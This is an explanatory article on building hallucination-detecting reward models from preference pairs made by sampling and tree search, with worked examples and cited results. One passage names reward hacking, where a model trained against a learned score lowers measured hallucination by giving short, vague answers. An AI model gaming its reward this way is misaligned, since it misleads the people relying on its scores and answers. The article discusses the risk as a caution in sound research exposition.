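# Training reward models to detect hallucinations on preference data generated by search

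## What is a hallucination-detecting reward model, and why generate its training data automatically?

A hallucination-detecting reward model is a language model that scores how free another language model's text is of hallucination, meaning content that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. Some of these models score a whole answer, while others score each sentence or line of reasoning to show where an answer goes wrong. Both kinds learn from examples of better and worse text. People can create these examples by marking mistakes in answers, or a program can create them by generating many possible continuations of an answer, estimating which are more reliable, and pairing better ones with worse ones.

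Language models still hallucinate despite large gains in factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of the questions right, and its net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) implies that it gets about 12% wrong. Greater knowledge does not by itself make a model abstain more. An earlier version, Fable 5.1, had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured at the time, yet it gave an answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5.

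### False statements and unsupported ones

A model makes a factual error if it gives 1965 as the year Albert Einstein died, because he died in 1955. It contradicts its source if it reads a document that gives the drummer Buddy Rich's birthplace as New York and then writes that he came from Chicago. Both examples come from *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to grade a model's reasoning.

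The two failures often occur together, but they don't have to. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks measure hallucination, separates factuality, which is consistency with what is known about the world, from faithfulness, which is support from a particular source. A summary that adds Rich's true birthplace to an article that never mentions it is factual but unfaithful, and a detector that draws only on general knowledge will pass it. A detector that only compares an answer with a document will instead pass a summary that repeats the article's mistake, which is faithful but false.

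Hallucinations are harder to detect when they cite a real source but misstate what it says. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations about law, medicine, research and code, gives the example of a claim about SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual questions. The claim cited the right paper with the right details, but it described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time. Checking only that the citation existed would not have caught the error.

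Researchers disagree about whether reasoning mistakes count as hallucination. Fan and colleagues exclude them, classifying 1 + 1 = 3 as faulty reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier find that the most common definition is broader, covering nonsensical as well as unfaithful content. The disagreement matters in practice because many methods for scoring steps were developed for mathematics, where a bad step is usually a wrong calculation. Training a model to detect such errors does not by itself teach it to detect fabrications such as an invented court case.

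### Scoring answers, scoring steps

Reward models became familiar through reinforcement learning from human feedback, part of the training behind ChatGPT. In this method, people compare different responses to the same request, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes. A reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which response a person would prefer, and it can then score responses that nobody has read. A hallucination-detecting reward model works the same way, but scores responses for reliability instead of general preference.

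A preference pair consists of two texts for the same prompt and a label showing which is better. The label is relative, so two short biographies of Buddy Rich can make a usable pair even if both contain errors, as long as one contains fewer. The texts can also be much shorter than a whole answer. For example, a pair can consist of two alternative third sentences that follow the same first two, which isolates the choice of that one sentence.

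An outcome reward model scores the finished answer. If a four-sentence biography gives the wrong birthplace in its third sentence, the model returns one fairly low number, which doesn't show where the error is. A process reward model scores each step, and might return 0.95, 0.92, 0.08 and 0.90 for the same four sentences. Lee and Hockenmaier write that the term usually refers to a language model with a small component added to its last layer to output a number. What counts as a step is partly a matter of convention. Simple rules split the text at sentence ends or blank lines, but models format their answers differently, so the same rule can produce steps of very different sizes.

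The extra detail matters most when a solution reaches the right answer despite an error along the way. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with the errors located. On olympiad-level problems, 51.8% of the solutions that reached the correct answer contained an invalid step. A scorer trained only to predict whether the final answer is right would not be trained to give those solutions lower scores.

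Preference pairs can also train a language model without a separate scorer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the model more likely to produce the better text in each pair and less likely to produce the worse one, compared with the original model before training. The trained model can also score text, because the change in a text's probability from the original model to the trained one indicates how strongly training favoured text of that sort. Lee and Hockenmaier note that each evaluation needs a second pass through the original model, which doubles the computation.

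### What people do with the scores

The most direct use of the reward model is to flag probable errors for a reader. An editor checking a long answer could start with the lowest-scoring sentences. The system flags sentences that score below a threshold, and its quality is usually measured by precision, recall and F1.

Suppose that 20 of 100 sentences contain a hallucination. A detector flags 25 sentences, and 15 of its flags are correct. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of the real errors that the detector catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

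F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything. Flagging all 100 sentences would give perfect recall, but precision would fall to 20% and F1 to 0.33. Accuracy is more misleading, because a detector that never flags anything would classify about 80 of the 100 sentences correctly while missing every hallucination.

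Moving the threshold raises one measure and lowers the other. OpenAI found the same trade-off with CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of ChatGPT's code. When CriticGPT searched for bugs more aggressively, it found more real ones but also reported more imaginary ones. F1 scores from different tests are often not comparable. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test marks errors by character, word, named entity or sentence, and on the metric used with each.

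A second use is to choose among candidate answers. In best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to the same question and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This needs no threshold, since only the order of the candidates matters. The chosen answer can be no better than the best candidate, so if all N contain the same invented date, the chosen answer will too. The system can also use the scores to choose between possible next steps while the model is still writing an answer.

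The third use is to supply a training signal. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This is the most demanding use, because the model being trained adapts to the scorer, including its errors. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that learned scores remain proxies for the real objective, and they list reward hacking as a risk, where the reward rises but the thing it was meant to measure does not improve. For example, a model might hallucinate less by giving short, vague answers that also tell the reader less.

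### Why human labels run short

Training a step-scoring model requires a label for every step, and careful labelling is slow. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check just over 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions. This took around 10 hours, or about five minutes a claim, because the students had to understand the academic papers before they could judge whether a paper supported the claim attributed to it. At that pace, 100,000 claims would take more than 8,000 hours, roughly four years of full-time work for one person. The two students still disagreed on about 7.5% of the judgements about content.

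People have labelled some 800,000 individual steps of mathematical reasoning for a single public dataset. But a competent reader can often check a line of algebra from the page alone, while checking a claim about a medical guideline requires finding the guideline. Even for reasoning steps, *ScalePRM* (2025) describes having an expert judge each one as prohibitively expensive at scale. Yang and colleagues add that the cost rises as reasoning gets longer, and that evaluators may themselves need a model's help on tasks near or beyond expert level.

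Mistakes also become harder to spot as models improve. OpenAI reported in 2024 that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became more subtle, and the people rating its answers had more trouble finding them. The company developed CriticGPT to help them by writing critiques of the answers. Reviewers who had these critiques outperformed those who did not 60% of the time, but OpenAI acknowledged that on an extremely complex task, even an expert with this help may not be able to judge the answer correctly.

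The main reason to generate training data automatically is to get more of it. *Athena* (2025), a paper on training process reward models with less data, treats human labels as the accurate option and lists expense as their only drawback.

### Letting a program make the comparisons

According to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), two substitutes for human labellers dominate. One is a judge model, a language model prompted to grade another model's text. Judges can match human verdicts fairly closely when they are given the evidence. Fan and colleagues' judge, which fetches and reads the full text of cited sources, matched the agreed human verdict on content in 87.9% of cases, compared with 92.5% agreement between the two humans.

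The other substitute scores a step by the results of continuing from it. *Athena* describes the version introduced by Math-Shepherd, in which a model completes an unfinished solution several times from the step in question and a program counts how many of these completions, known as rollouts, reach the correct answer. A step from which most rollouts succeed gets a high value. Nobody has to read the step, but somebody has to know the correct answer to the question, and the method takes a lot of computation. Eight rollouts from each step of a ten-step solution means 80 completions to label one solution. The labels are also quite noisy, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* stresses how much they depend on the model that does the sampling.

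A more basic concern for hallucination detection is that counting successful rollouts measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether the step itself is free of error. Lee and Hockenmaier call the first property utility and the second validity. An answer can include a false aside and still end correctly, so experiments are needed to establish whether these labels can teach a model to detect false statements.

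Methods that compare continuations in this way are called search. Here, search means exploring the possible continuations of a writer model (the language model whose text is to be judged), not looking things up on the web. A search can simply sample a few next sentences and compare them, or it can build a tree of continuations and explore the promising branches more, as Monte Carlo tree search does.

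Building a working detector takes four stages. First, the writer model generates alternatives, such as two sentences that follow the same opening, one saying Buddy Rich came from New York and the other saying Chicago. Second, a program labels them, using rollouts or a judge model, and stores them as a preference pair with New York marked as better. Third, a reward model trains on many thousands of such pairs. Fourth, the trained reward model is used on text it has never seen, to flag hallucinations, select between outputs or provide a reward. A labelling mistake carries through to the later stages. If the program marks Chicago as better, the reward model trains towards the error, and no person has read the pair to catch it.

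## How does a search produce a more and a less reliable step?

The simplest way to get a better and a worse text is to ask the writer model the same question several times. Its answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random, and some contain fewer errors than others. A program scores the answers and pairs the best with the worst.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta had a model write 10 answers to each of about 4,000 prompts. VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results, measured the share of claims that the results supported. The researchers paired the two answers with the widest gap in that share, provided that the gap exceeded 10 percentage points and the lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Deleting doubtful statements makes an answer both more accurate and shorter,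 so without the length limit the shorter answer would tend to win, and a model trained on the pairs could learn to write shorter answers rather than truthful ones. The procedure produced 3,700 pairs.

### What a pair of whole answers hides

Suppose that one four-sentence biography of Buddy Rich contains one false sentence and another contains three. Pairing them as preference data doesn't show which sentences made the first one better, and the preferred biography still contains a false sentence.

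Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, show how this affects training. In DPO, the change in an answer's probability from the original model, π_ref, to the model in training, π, breaks down into one term per sentence. For an answer y made of sentences s₁ to s_N:

log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = Σᵢ log [π(sᵢ | earlier text) / π_ref(sᵢ | earlier text)]

Every sentence contributes a term, so training makes the false sentence in the better biography more likely and the one true sentence in the worse biography less likely.

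Their remedy is to have an annotator model mark each sentence as true or false. Training then ignores false sentences in the preferred answer and true sentences in the rejected one. Training raised the share of hallucination-free sentences written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 49.19% to 68.44% without these masks and to 77.53% with them. The same annotator supplied both the training labels and the test scores, though, which probably inflates the result. On FactScore, a separate measure of factual precision, the masks raised the score only from 23.43% to 25.56%.

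Even with masks, sentences from two biographies are hard to compare because they follow different text. If one biography's third sentence is worse than the other's, the cause could be what the model chose to write there or something it wrote two sentences earlier.

### Branching from a shared opening

The search holds the earlier text fixed and compares alternative next sentences, called sibling steps. Because siblings follow the same text, a difference in how their answers turn out points to the sentence where they split. *Branch2Skill* (2026), which uses reasoning trees to extract reusable lessons for language models, relies on this property.

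*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) gives the comparison an exact form. If Y is the final outcome, the effect of replacing step a with step a′ is

θ(a, a′) = E[ Y with a′ − Y with a | the text so far ]

where E stands for the average over everything that could happen afterwards. Starting again from the beginning estimates something else, because it throws away the text so far and changes every later step too.

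*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents SENTINEL, a method for models that describe images, which branches in this way without looking ahead. SENTINEL samples several candidates for the next sentence of a description and extracts the objects each one mentions. Two object-detection programs then look for those objects in the image. A sentence counts as hallucinated if both detectors fail to find an object it mentions, and as clean if both find all of them. SENTINEL pairs a clean candidate with a hallucinated one, adds the clean sentence to the description, and repeats this for the next sentence.

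The choice of which sentence to continue from makes a large difference to how much training reduces hallucination. The original model hallucinated in 52.7% of its responses on the Object HalBench test. Training on pairs gathered after sentences without hallucinations cut the rate to 4.3%, compared with 8.6% when the system continued from whatever sentence the model would normally have written and 14.3% when it continued from hallucinated sentences. Peng and colleagues also found that removing invented objects from the second sentence of a description made them less likely in later sentences, which is an argument for judging a sentence partly by what follows it.

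The candidates should also come from the writer model itself. When Gu and colleagues took both answers in each pair from a different model, the trained model's score fell from 77.53% to 59.43%. They also tried showing the writer model a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. The trained model then scored 39.43%, below the 49.19% it had scored before training. This may be because the preferred answers contained facts that the model did not know, so training rewarded it for stating things it had no basis for.

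### Rollouts and step values

SENTINEL can judge a sentence on its own because detectors can look for a chair in a picture. In many tasks there is no such direct test, but a program can still check finished answers, so the tree method relies on rollouts. It samples k sibling steps, runs N rollouts from each, and averages their scores into a step value:

V(step) = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score_N) / N

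If each completion is either right or wrong, V is the share that are right. The program then compares sibling steps in pairs and keeps a pair only if their values differ by at least a set margin. *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method with a margin of 0.375 to train a scorer for reasoning problems.

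In an invented example, the question is "In which US state was the drummer Buddy Rich born?" and the reference answer is New York. The writer model has written one opening sentence. The program then samples three continuations and runs eight rollouts from each.

| Candidate next sentence | Correct rollouts | Step value |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in New York City. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| He grew up in a family of performers. | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
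| He came from Chicago. | 2 of 8 | 0.250 |

With a margin of 0.375, the program keeps two of the three possible pairs. The New York sentence's value is 0.625 higher than the Chicago sentence's, and the family sentence's value is exactly 0.375 higher than the Chicago sentence's, which just meets the margin. The New York sentence's value is only 0.25 higher than the family sentence's, so the program drops that pair. This is right for a hallucination detector here, because both sentences are true. The New York sentence has a higher value only because it settles the question, while the family sentence leaves room for a later mistake.

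Eight rollouts are a small sample. If one more completion from the family sentence had gone wrong, the sentence's value would have been 0.5 and its pair with Chicago would have disappeared. A wider margin removes more of these borderline pairs but also leaves less data. With a margin of 0.5, only the pair of New York and Chicago would remain. He and colleagues found that raising the margin improved their scorer up to a point, but performance fell once the margin reached 0.5. They attributed the drop to losing comparisons between similar steps. Rollouts can also mislabel a step for reasons that no margin can fix.

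Comparing three siblings triples the number of rollouts at each point in the answer, and many of those rollouts go to continuations that look hopeless after two or three tries.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) distributes the rollouts less evenly. It comes from game-playing programs and was part of AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players. For text, the question is the root of the tree, and each branch is a possible next sentence instead of a possible move.

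The search runs in rounds of four phases. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a version designed to reduce hallucination. In selection, the program starts at the root and moves down through sentences it has already tried until it reaches one with no continuations. In expansion, the writer model samples several next sentences. In evaluation, the model completes the answer several times from each new sentence, and the average score of the completions becomes that sentence's starting value. In backpropagation, the program uses the results to update the value of every earlier sentence on the path. The rounds continue until the program reaches a set limit or finds a finished answer with a good enough score.

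The backpropagation update is a running average. If a sentence had value V after N visits and a new round returns the score r, then

V_new = (V × N + r) / (N + 1)

If a sentence has a value of 0.6 after four visits, a new score of 0.9 raises the value to (0.6 × 4 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.66. After 40 visits, the same score would raise it by less than 0.01.

Selection has to balance two aims. Always following the highest value would abandon a good sentence after one unlucky rollout, while spreading the visits evenly would bring back the original waste. The usual rule, UCT (short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), adds a bonus for neglected sentences:

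UCT = V + w × √( ln N_parent / N )

Here N is the number of visits to the sentence, N_parent is the number of visits to the text it continues, and w sets the size of the bonus. Suppose w is 0.4 and the parent has had 20 visits, of which five went to the sentence with value 0.66 and one went to a sibling with value 0.5.

- Value 0.66, five visits: 0.66 + 0.4 × √(ln 20 / 5) ≈ 0.97
- Value 0.50, one visit: 0.50 + 0.4 × √(ln 20 / 1) ≈ 1.19

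Between these two, the program picks the sibling with the lower value, because a single visit is weak evidence against it. If that visit returns a score of 0.3, the sibling's value drops to 0.4 over two visits and its UCT score falls to about 0.89. The better-tested sentence still scores about 0.97, so the program would now pick that one instead.

After the search, a program that only needs a good answer can follow the highest-valued sentences and discard the rest of the tree. Preference data also needs the lower-valued branches, because they supply the less reliable steps. *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (2024) describes gathering step-level pairs for mathematics by comparing the values of nodes in each finished tree. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, researchers use data from MCTS to train both writer models and reward models. Some researchers keep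 only the better examples. *Reasoning Matters* (2026), for example, deals with hallucination in models that reason about images and uses the search to find preferred examples of reasoning.

The uneven spending creates a difficulty for pairs, however. MCTS visits weak branches less often, so the value of the worse sentence rests on less evidence than the value of the better one. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, turned the visit counts into a measure of confidence. At each depth they paired the siblings with the highest and lowest values, then softened the label by

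α = 1 / (visits to the better step / visits to the worse step + 1)

If the better step gets nine visits and the worse one gets three, α is 0.25, and training treats the label as having a one in four chance of being reversed. If both steps got equal visits, α would be 0.5 and training would favor neither step.

Xie and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with DPO on either step-level pairs or pairs of whole answers, using a similar amount of computation for each. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 74.8% with step-level pairs, compared with 63.1% with whole answers. The lead was much smaller on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, at 76.4% to 75.3%. On the competition problems of the MATH dataset, whole answers did slightly better, at 32.9% to 32.2%, when the search had no worked solutions to draw on. The benefit of locating the better step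 therefore seems to vary a lot between tasks, although these figures measure correct answers and not hallucination.

Part of the reason may be that MCTS doesn't suit language as well as it suits board games. Two Go moves are either the same or different, but "Rich was born in New York" and "New York was Rich's birthplace" make the same claim in different words. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, point out that standard UCT keeps a separate visit count for each wording. In one of their trees, a reworded version of a derivation the search had already visited eight times got the same exploration bonus as a truly different approach. They proved that, in the long run, if every inferior option comes in m equivalent versions, exploring them takes m times as much search. They replace the count with an estimate, based on the model's internal representations,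 of how familiar a step is. Applying this method in both training and use raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.96 points over standard MCTS with Qwen2.5-7B and by 4.37 points with Qwen3-4B.

Two siblings that word the same claim differently can also receive different values by chance, and a scorer trained on them as a preference pair would learn to prefer one phrasing over the other.

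### OSCAR, a tree search for image descriptions

OSCAR (Online Self-Calibration) is the fullest application of MCTS pairs to hallucination. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built it for models that describe images, and present it in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They began with two pilot experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

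In one pilot, instead of using search, they trained LLaVA on detailed captions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and LLaVA hallucinated more. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, its score fell below the original 85.87, and it fell further as the number of training captions grew from 2,500 to 10,000. On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, the share of responses with at least one hallucination rose from 31.2% to 62.7%.

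Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the captions and what LLaVA can perceive. The stronger model's captions include details such as a computer mouse or a small glass object in a corner. LLaVA can't reliably make these out, so it learns to guess at plausible details. This fits Gu and colleagues' result with the reference document. Caption length could also explain some of the increase. The share of mentioned objects that were invented rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%, and a caption that lists more objects is more likely to include at least one invented object.

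The other pilot tested whether LLaVA could check its own descriptions. The model described 500 images, and for each object it had invented, the researchers asked it whether that object was in the image. If it answered no, they deleted the object from the description. On CHAIR, a standard metric for invented objects, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object (the sentence-level CHAIR rate) fell from 49.0% to 36.0%. The share of object mentions that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

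So the model often answers correctly that an object is absent when asked about it directly, even though it has just mentioned that object unprompted. But the pilot only included questions about objects known to be absent. A model that answered no to everything would have brought both rates to zero, so the pilot measures how many errors the check can catch, but not how many true statements it would reject. LLaVA's POPE score is somewhat reassuring, because POPE also includes questions about objects that are present.

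OSCAR builds its tree one sentence at a time. When it expands a branch, it samples several next sentences and filters out those too similar to one another, which removes some of the rewordings that cause problems in standard MCTS. It selects branches with PUCT, a variant of UCT that multiplies the exploration bonus by the sentence's probability under the model, so the search tries likely sentences sooner. Xie and colleagues had used the same rule.

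OSCAR gives each new sentence a value with two parts, a process reward and an outcome reward. For the process reward, OSCAR shows the model the image and its sentence, asks whether the sentence mentions anything absent from the image, and takes the probability of the answer "No". For the outcome reward, the model finishes the description in a single rollout, always choosing its most likely next word. A program then extracts the objects from the finished description, and the outcome reward is 0 if any of them is missing from the list of objects known to be in the image. Otherwise the model rates the description from 0 to 10 for consistency, fluency and lack of repetition, and the outcome reward is that rating divided by 10.

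Suppose, as an invented example, that the sentence "A man sits at a table" gets 0.90 from the self-check, and that its rollout contains no invented objects and scores 8 out of 10. Its value is 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70. The sentence "The table looks ready for dinner" gets 0.95 from the self-check, but its rollout describes a wine glass that isn't there and scores 0, so its value is 0.95 + 0 = 0.95. The dinner sentence has a slightly higher self-check score but a much lower value because it led the model into an error.

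OSCAR's strict test for complete descriptions takes its list of known objects from the dataset, so OSCAR isn't purely self-taught and needs images whose contents are already labelled. The list covers only the object categories of COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, so the test misses wrong colours, wrong positions and invented objects outside those categories.

OSCAR takes two kinds of preference pair from each finished tree. The first consists of the highest-valued and lowest-valued complete descriptions, and it has the same weakness as any pair of whole answers. For the second, OSCAR follows the best path and, at each depth, pairs the chosen sentence with its worst sibling if their values differ by at least 0.05, a small gap given that a sentence's value can range from 0 to 2. A round of search yields 120,000 pairs, and DPO trains the model on them. The improved model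 then runs the search again to produce new pairs, for three rounds in total.

| Model | CHAIR, sentence level (%) | AMBER responses with a hallucination (%) | AMBER coverage (%) | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0 | 31.2 | 49.6 | 32.5 |
| after round 1 | 32.0 | 22.1 | 46.0 | 32.9 |
| after round 3 | 27.6 | 17.2 | 45.7 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.8 | 30.3 | 50.9 | 37.6 |
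| after round 1 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 45.8 | 37.4 |
| after round 3 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 |

Hallucination fell sharply in both models, and by more in the larger one. Coverage, the share of an image's objects that the description mentions, also fell. For the 7B model, coverage fell by about 8% of its original level, while the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination fell by 45%, so saying less can explain only part of the improvement. Scores on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, rose for the smaller model and fell slightly for the larger one. The 7B model's POPE score rose only from 85.87 to 86.22. Training seems to have changed what the model writes more than its ability to tell whether an object is present.

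It is harder to say how much of this came from tree search. Chen, Yang and colleagues credit MCTS with cutting the sentence-level CHAIR rate from 46.7% to 32.0% in a single round, but the version at 46.7% lacked the outcome reward as well as the search. With the self-check as the only reward, adding MCTS lowered the rate only to 45.6%. MCTS with only the outcome reward reached 44.0%, and MCTS with both rewards reached 32.0%. They did not report a version with both rewards and no tree search, which would have isolated the effect of the search. The closest comparison is a baseline that reached 38.4% using the same hallucination-detection reward with beam search, a simpler method that keeps a few of the best partial answers at each step.

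SENTINEL gives another reason for doubt. It uses no rollouts and trained the same 7B model on only 8,600 pairs, yet the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination fell from 35.5% to 14.6%, compared with a fall from 31.2% to 17.2% for OSCAR. With the 13B model, OSCAR did better, ending at 8.0% against SENTINEL's 11.7%. The same models had different starting figures, which suggests that the two teams ran the test slightly differently, so small gaps mean little. Still, where a program can check each sentence directly, looking ahead may not be worth the extra computation.

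OSCAR trains only the writer model, not a separate reward model that could score text from another system, although its sibling pairs have the right form for training one. Cheng and colleagues trained such a reward model for hallucination on answers from their search trees, and He and colleagues trained one for reasoning problems.

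## What decides which step counts as reliable?

A search can produce thousands of alternative sentences, but a program needs a reliability test to rank them. Researchers mostly use five: matching a known answer, checking claims against documents, measuring the writer model's confidence, scoring with a judge model, and running a model trained to mark false sentences. The choice matters because two tests can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

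In an invented example, the question is again which US state Buddy Rich came from, and the search has produced two finished answers. Rich was actually born in 1917.

- Answer A: "Buddy Rich was a jazz drummer. He was born in 1927. His parents performed in vaudeville. He came from New York."
- Answer B: "Buddy Rich was a jazz drummer. He was born in 1917. His parents performed in vaudeville. He later led his own big band."

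A program that looks for the reference answer, New York, marks A right and B wrong because B never names a state, so it would store A as the better text. A program that checks each sentence against an encyclopedia scores A three out of four and B four out of four, so it would store B. A hallucination detector needs the second ordering, although that ordering also rewards B even though it doesn't answer the question.

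| Test | What it measures | What it needs | Main cost | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Whether the final answer is right | Questions with known answers | Rollouts to reach a final answer | Passes false statements made along the way |
| Claim checking | Share of claims that documents support | Accurate documents on the subject | Several model calls per answer | Rejects true claims that the documents lack |
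| Model confidence | How often the model repeats the same answer | Only the model itself | Many samples per claim | Passes errors the model makes consistently |
| Judge model | The judge's opinion | A capable second model | About one call per text | Passes errors the judge shares |
| Sentence annotator | A predicted label for each sentence | Labelled sentences to train on | Training the annotator | Less dependable on unfamiliar subjects |

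### Matching a reference answer

The way to match answers that takes the least compute is to check whether a response contains the right words. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did this for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and counted a response as correct if it contained the listed answer. Word matching fails on paraphrases, such as "the Empire State" for New York, but a judge model given the reference answer can recognise them. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), the judge only compares the answer with the reference, which is much easier than recalling the fact.

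In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such a judge is. They had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, label 1,602 model-written answers using reference answers and supporting evidence. Four undergraduates then checked the labels and agreed with 97.4% of the "hallucination" labels and 99.0% of the others. The students may have agreed more readily because they were checking existing labels rather than labelling the answers from scratch.

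However, a judge may rely on its own knowledge when that conflicts with the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) investigates such failures. Some researchers allow this on purpose. The judge in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) could occasionally override the reference with world knowledge, and its verdicts were 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones.

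The test applies only to finished answers, however good the matching is. A search still needs rollouts to estimate the value of a single sentence, and the sentence with the wrong birth year could score well.

### Checking claims against documents

Claim checking can score a sentence directly, without waiting for the final answer. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) were among the first to build preference pairs this way, with a method called FactTune. They wanted to avoid human fact-checking, which had cost about $2,000 for 505 short biographies in earlier research.

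FactTune's first scoring method uses FactScore. GPT-3.5 splits a biography into atomic claims, which are single facts such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". A smaller model trained for fact-checking then classifies each claim as supported or unsupported by Wikipedia, and the biography's score is the share of supported claims.

To form pairs, FactTune compares every answer to a prompt with every other answer and prefers the one with the higher score, dropping ties. With n answers, this gives up to

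n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set give up to 13,320. A second dataset had six answers to each of 900 medical questions, for up to 13,500 pairs.

The all-pairs rule produces a lot of data, but the 45 pairs contain only ten different biographies. The rule also requires no minimum gap, whereas He and colleagues used a margin for step values. If two biographies each contain 20 claims and the checker supports 15 in one and 14 in the other, the first counts as better, even though two checking errors could reverse the order.

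*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used the same rule in a pilot study. Llama-2 7B wrote 10 biographies for each of 495 names, and the researchers compared all 45 possible pairs per name by FactScore, again dropping ties. DPO on these pairs raised the model's FactScore from 37.9% to 41.6%. When the preferred biographies came from a version of the model that could read retrieved documents, DPO lowered the score from 35.7% to 23.5%. The biographies written with retrieval were more accurate, so the labels were mostly right, but training on these pairs still did harm, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment with reference documents.

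For their main experiments on general instructions, Lin and colleagues sampled four responses and kept only the best and worst, which gave 3,315 pairs. They discarded a pair if the two responses differed by more than half a point, on a five-point scale, in how well they followed the instruction, so the remaining pairs differed mainly in factuality. Using every pair with a factuality gap of at least 0.2 produced 5,126 pairs but almost the same FactScore, 45.0% against 44.9%.

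Lin and colleagues also tested how closely different claim checkers agreed with people. Each checker counted the errors in a set of answers that human annotators had already marked. The researchers ranked the answers by error count and compared the checker's ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of answers in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

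| Checking model | Unit checked | τ with 5 retrieved passages | τ with 10 retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama 7B | Single claim | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2 70B | Single claim | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama 7B | Whole sentence | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Splitting sentences into claims helped more than doubling the evidence, and the larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one. But even the best checker, which Lin and colleagues adopted, agreed only weakly with the annotators. Its τ of 0.34 means that, ignoring ties, the checker and the annotators put 67% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing.

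False alarms remain a problem with systems newer than those 2024 models. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the claims its verifier rejected were true hallucinations. A second verifier would not have removed all the false alarms, since an audit found 113 cases in which both verifiers wrongly rejected the text. The whole project cost only about $50, so accuracy now seems to be the main limit on such labels.

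Some false alarms come from missing evidence. In one of Su and colleagues' cases, a model correctly identified Taylor Momsen as the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*. The retrieval system found no passage about Momsen, and the checker labelled the answer a hallucination. It accepted the same answer when given a relevant passage. Pairs labelled like this could train a reward model to penalize obscure facts.

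### Measuring the model's own confidence

FactTune's second method needs no documents because it relies on the fact that language models tend to answer more consistently when they are right. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times, and a program groups equivalent answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the biography's score is the average over its claims.

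An ambiguous question can make a model appear uncertain about a fact it has learned. For example, its answers to "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could be split between the cello and basketball. Asking "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" avoids this.

In the Buddy Rich example, suppose that 17 of 20 answers give 1917 as the birth year. The true sentence in B and the false one in A both score 17/20 = 0.85, because the method never checks whether the claim belongs to the largest group. The score measures how consistently the model answers a question, so it can miss an error on a fact the model usually gets right. It would also miss an error the model makes consistently, since 17 answers of 1927 would give the same score.

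Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on pairs from each route and used FactScore to count the claims in its new answers. For medical answers, they counted a correct claim only if it was relevant to the question.

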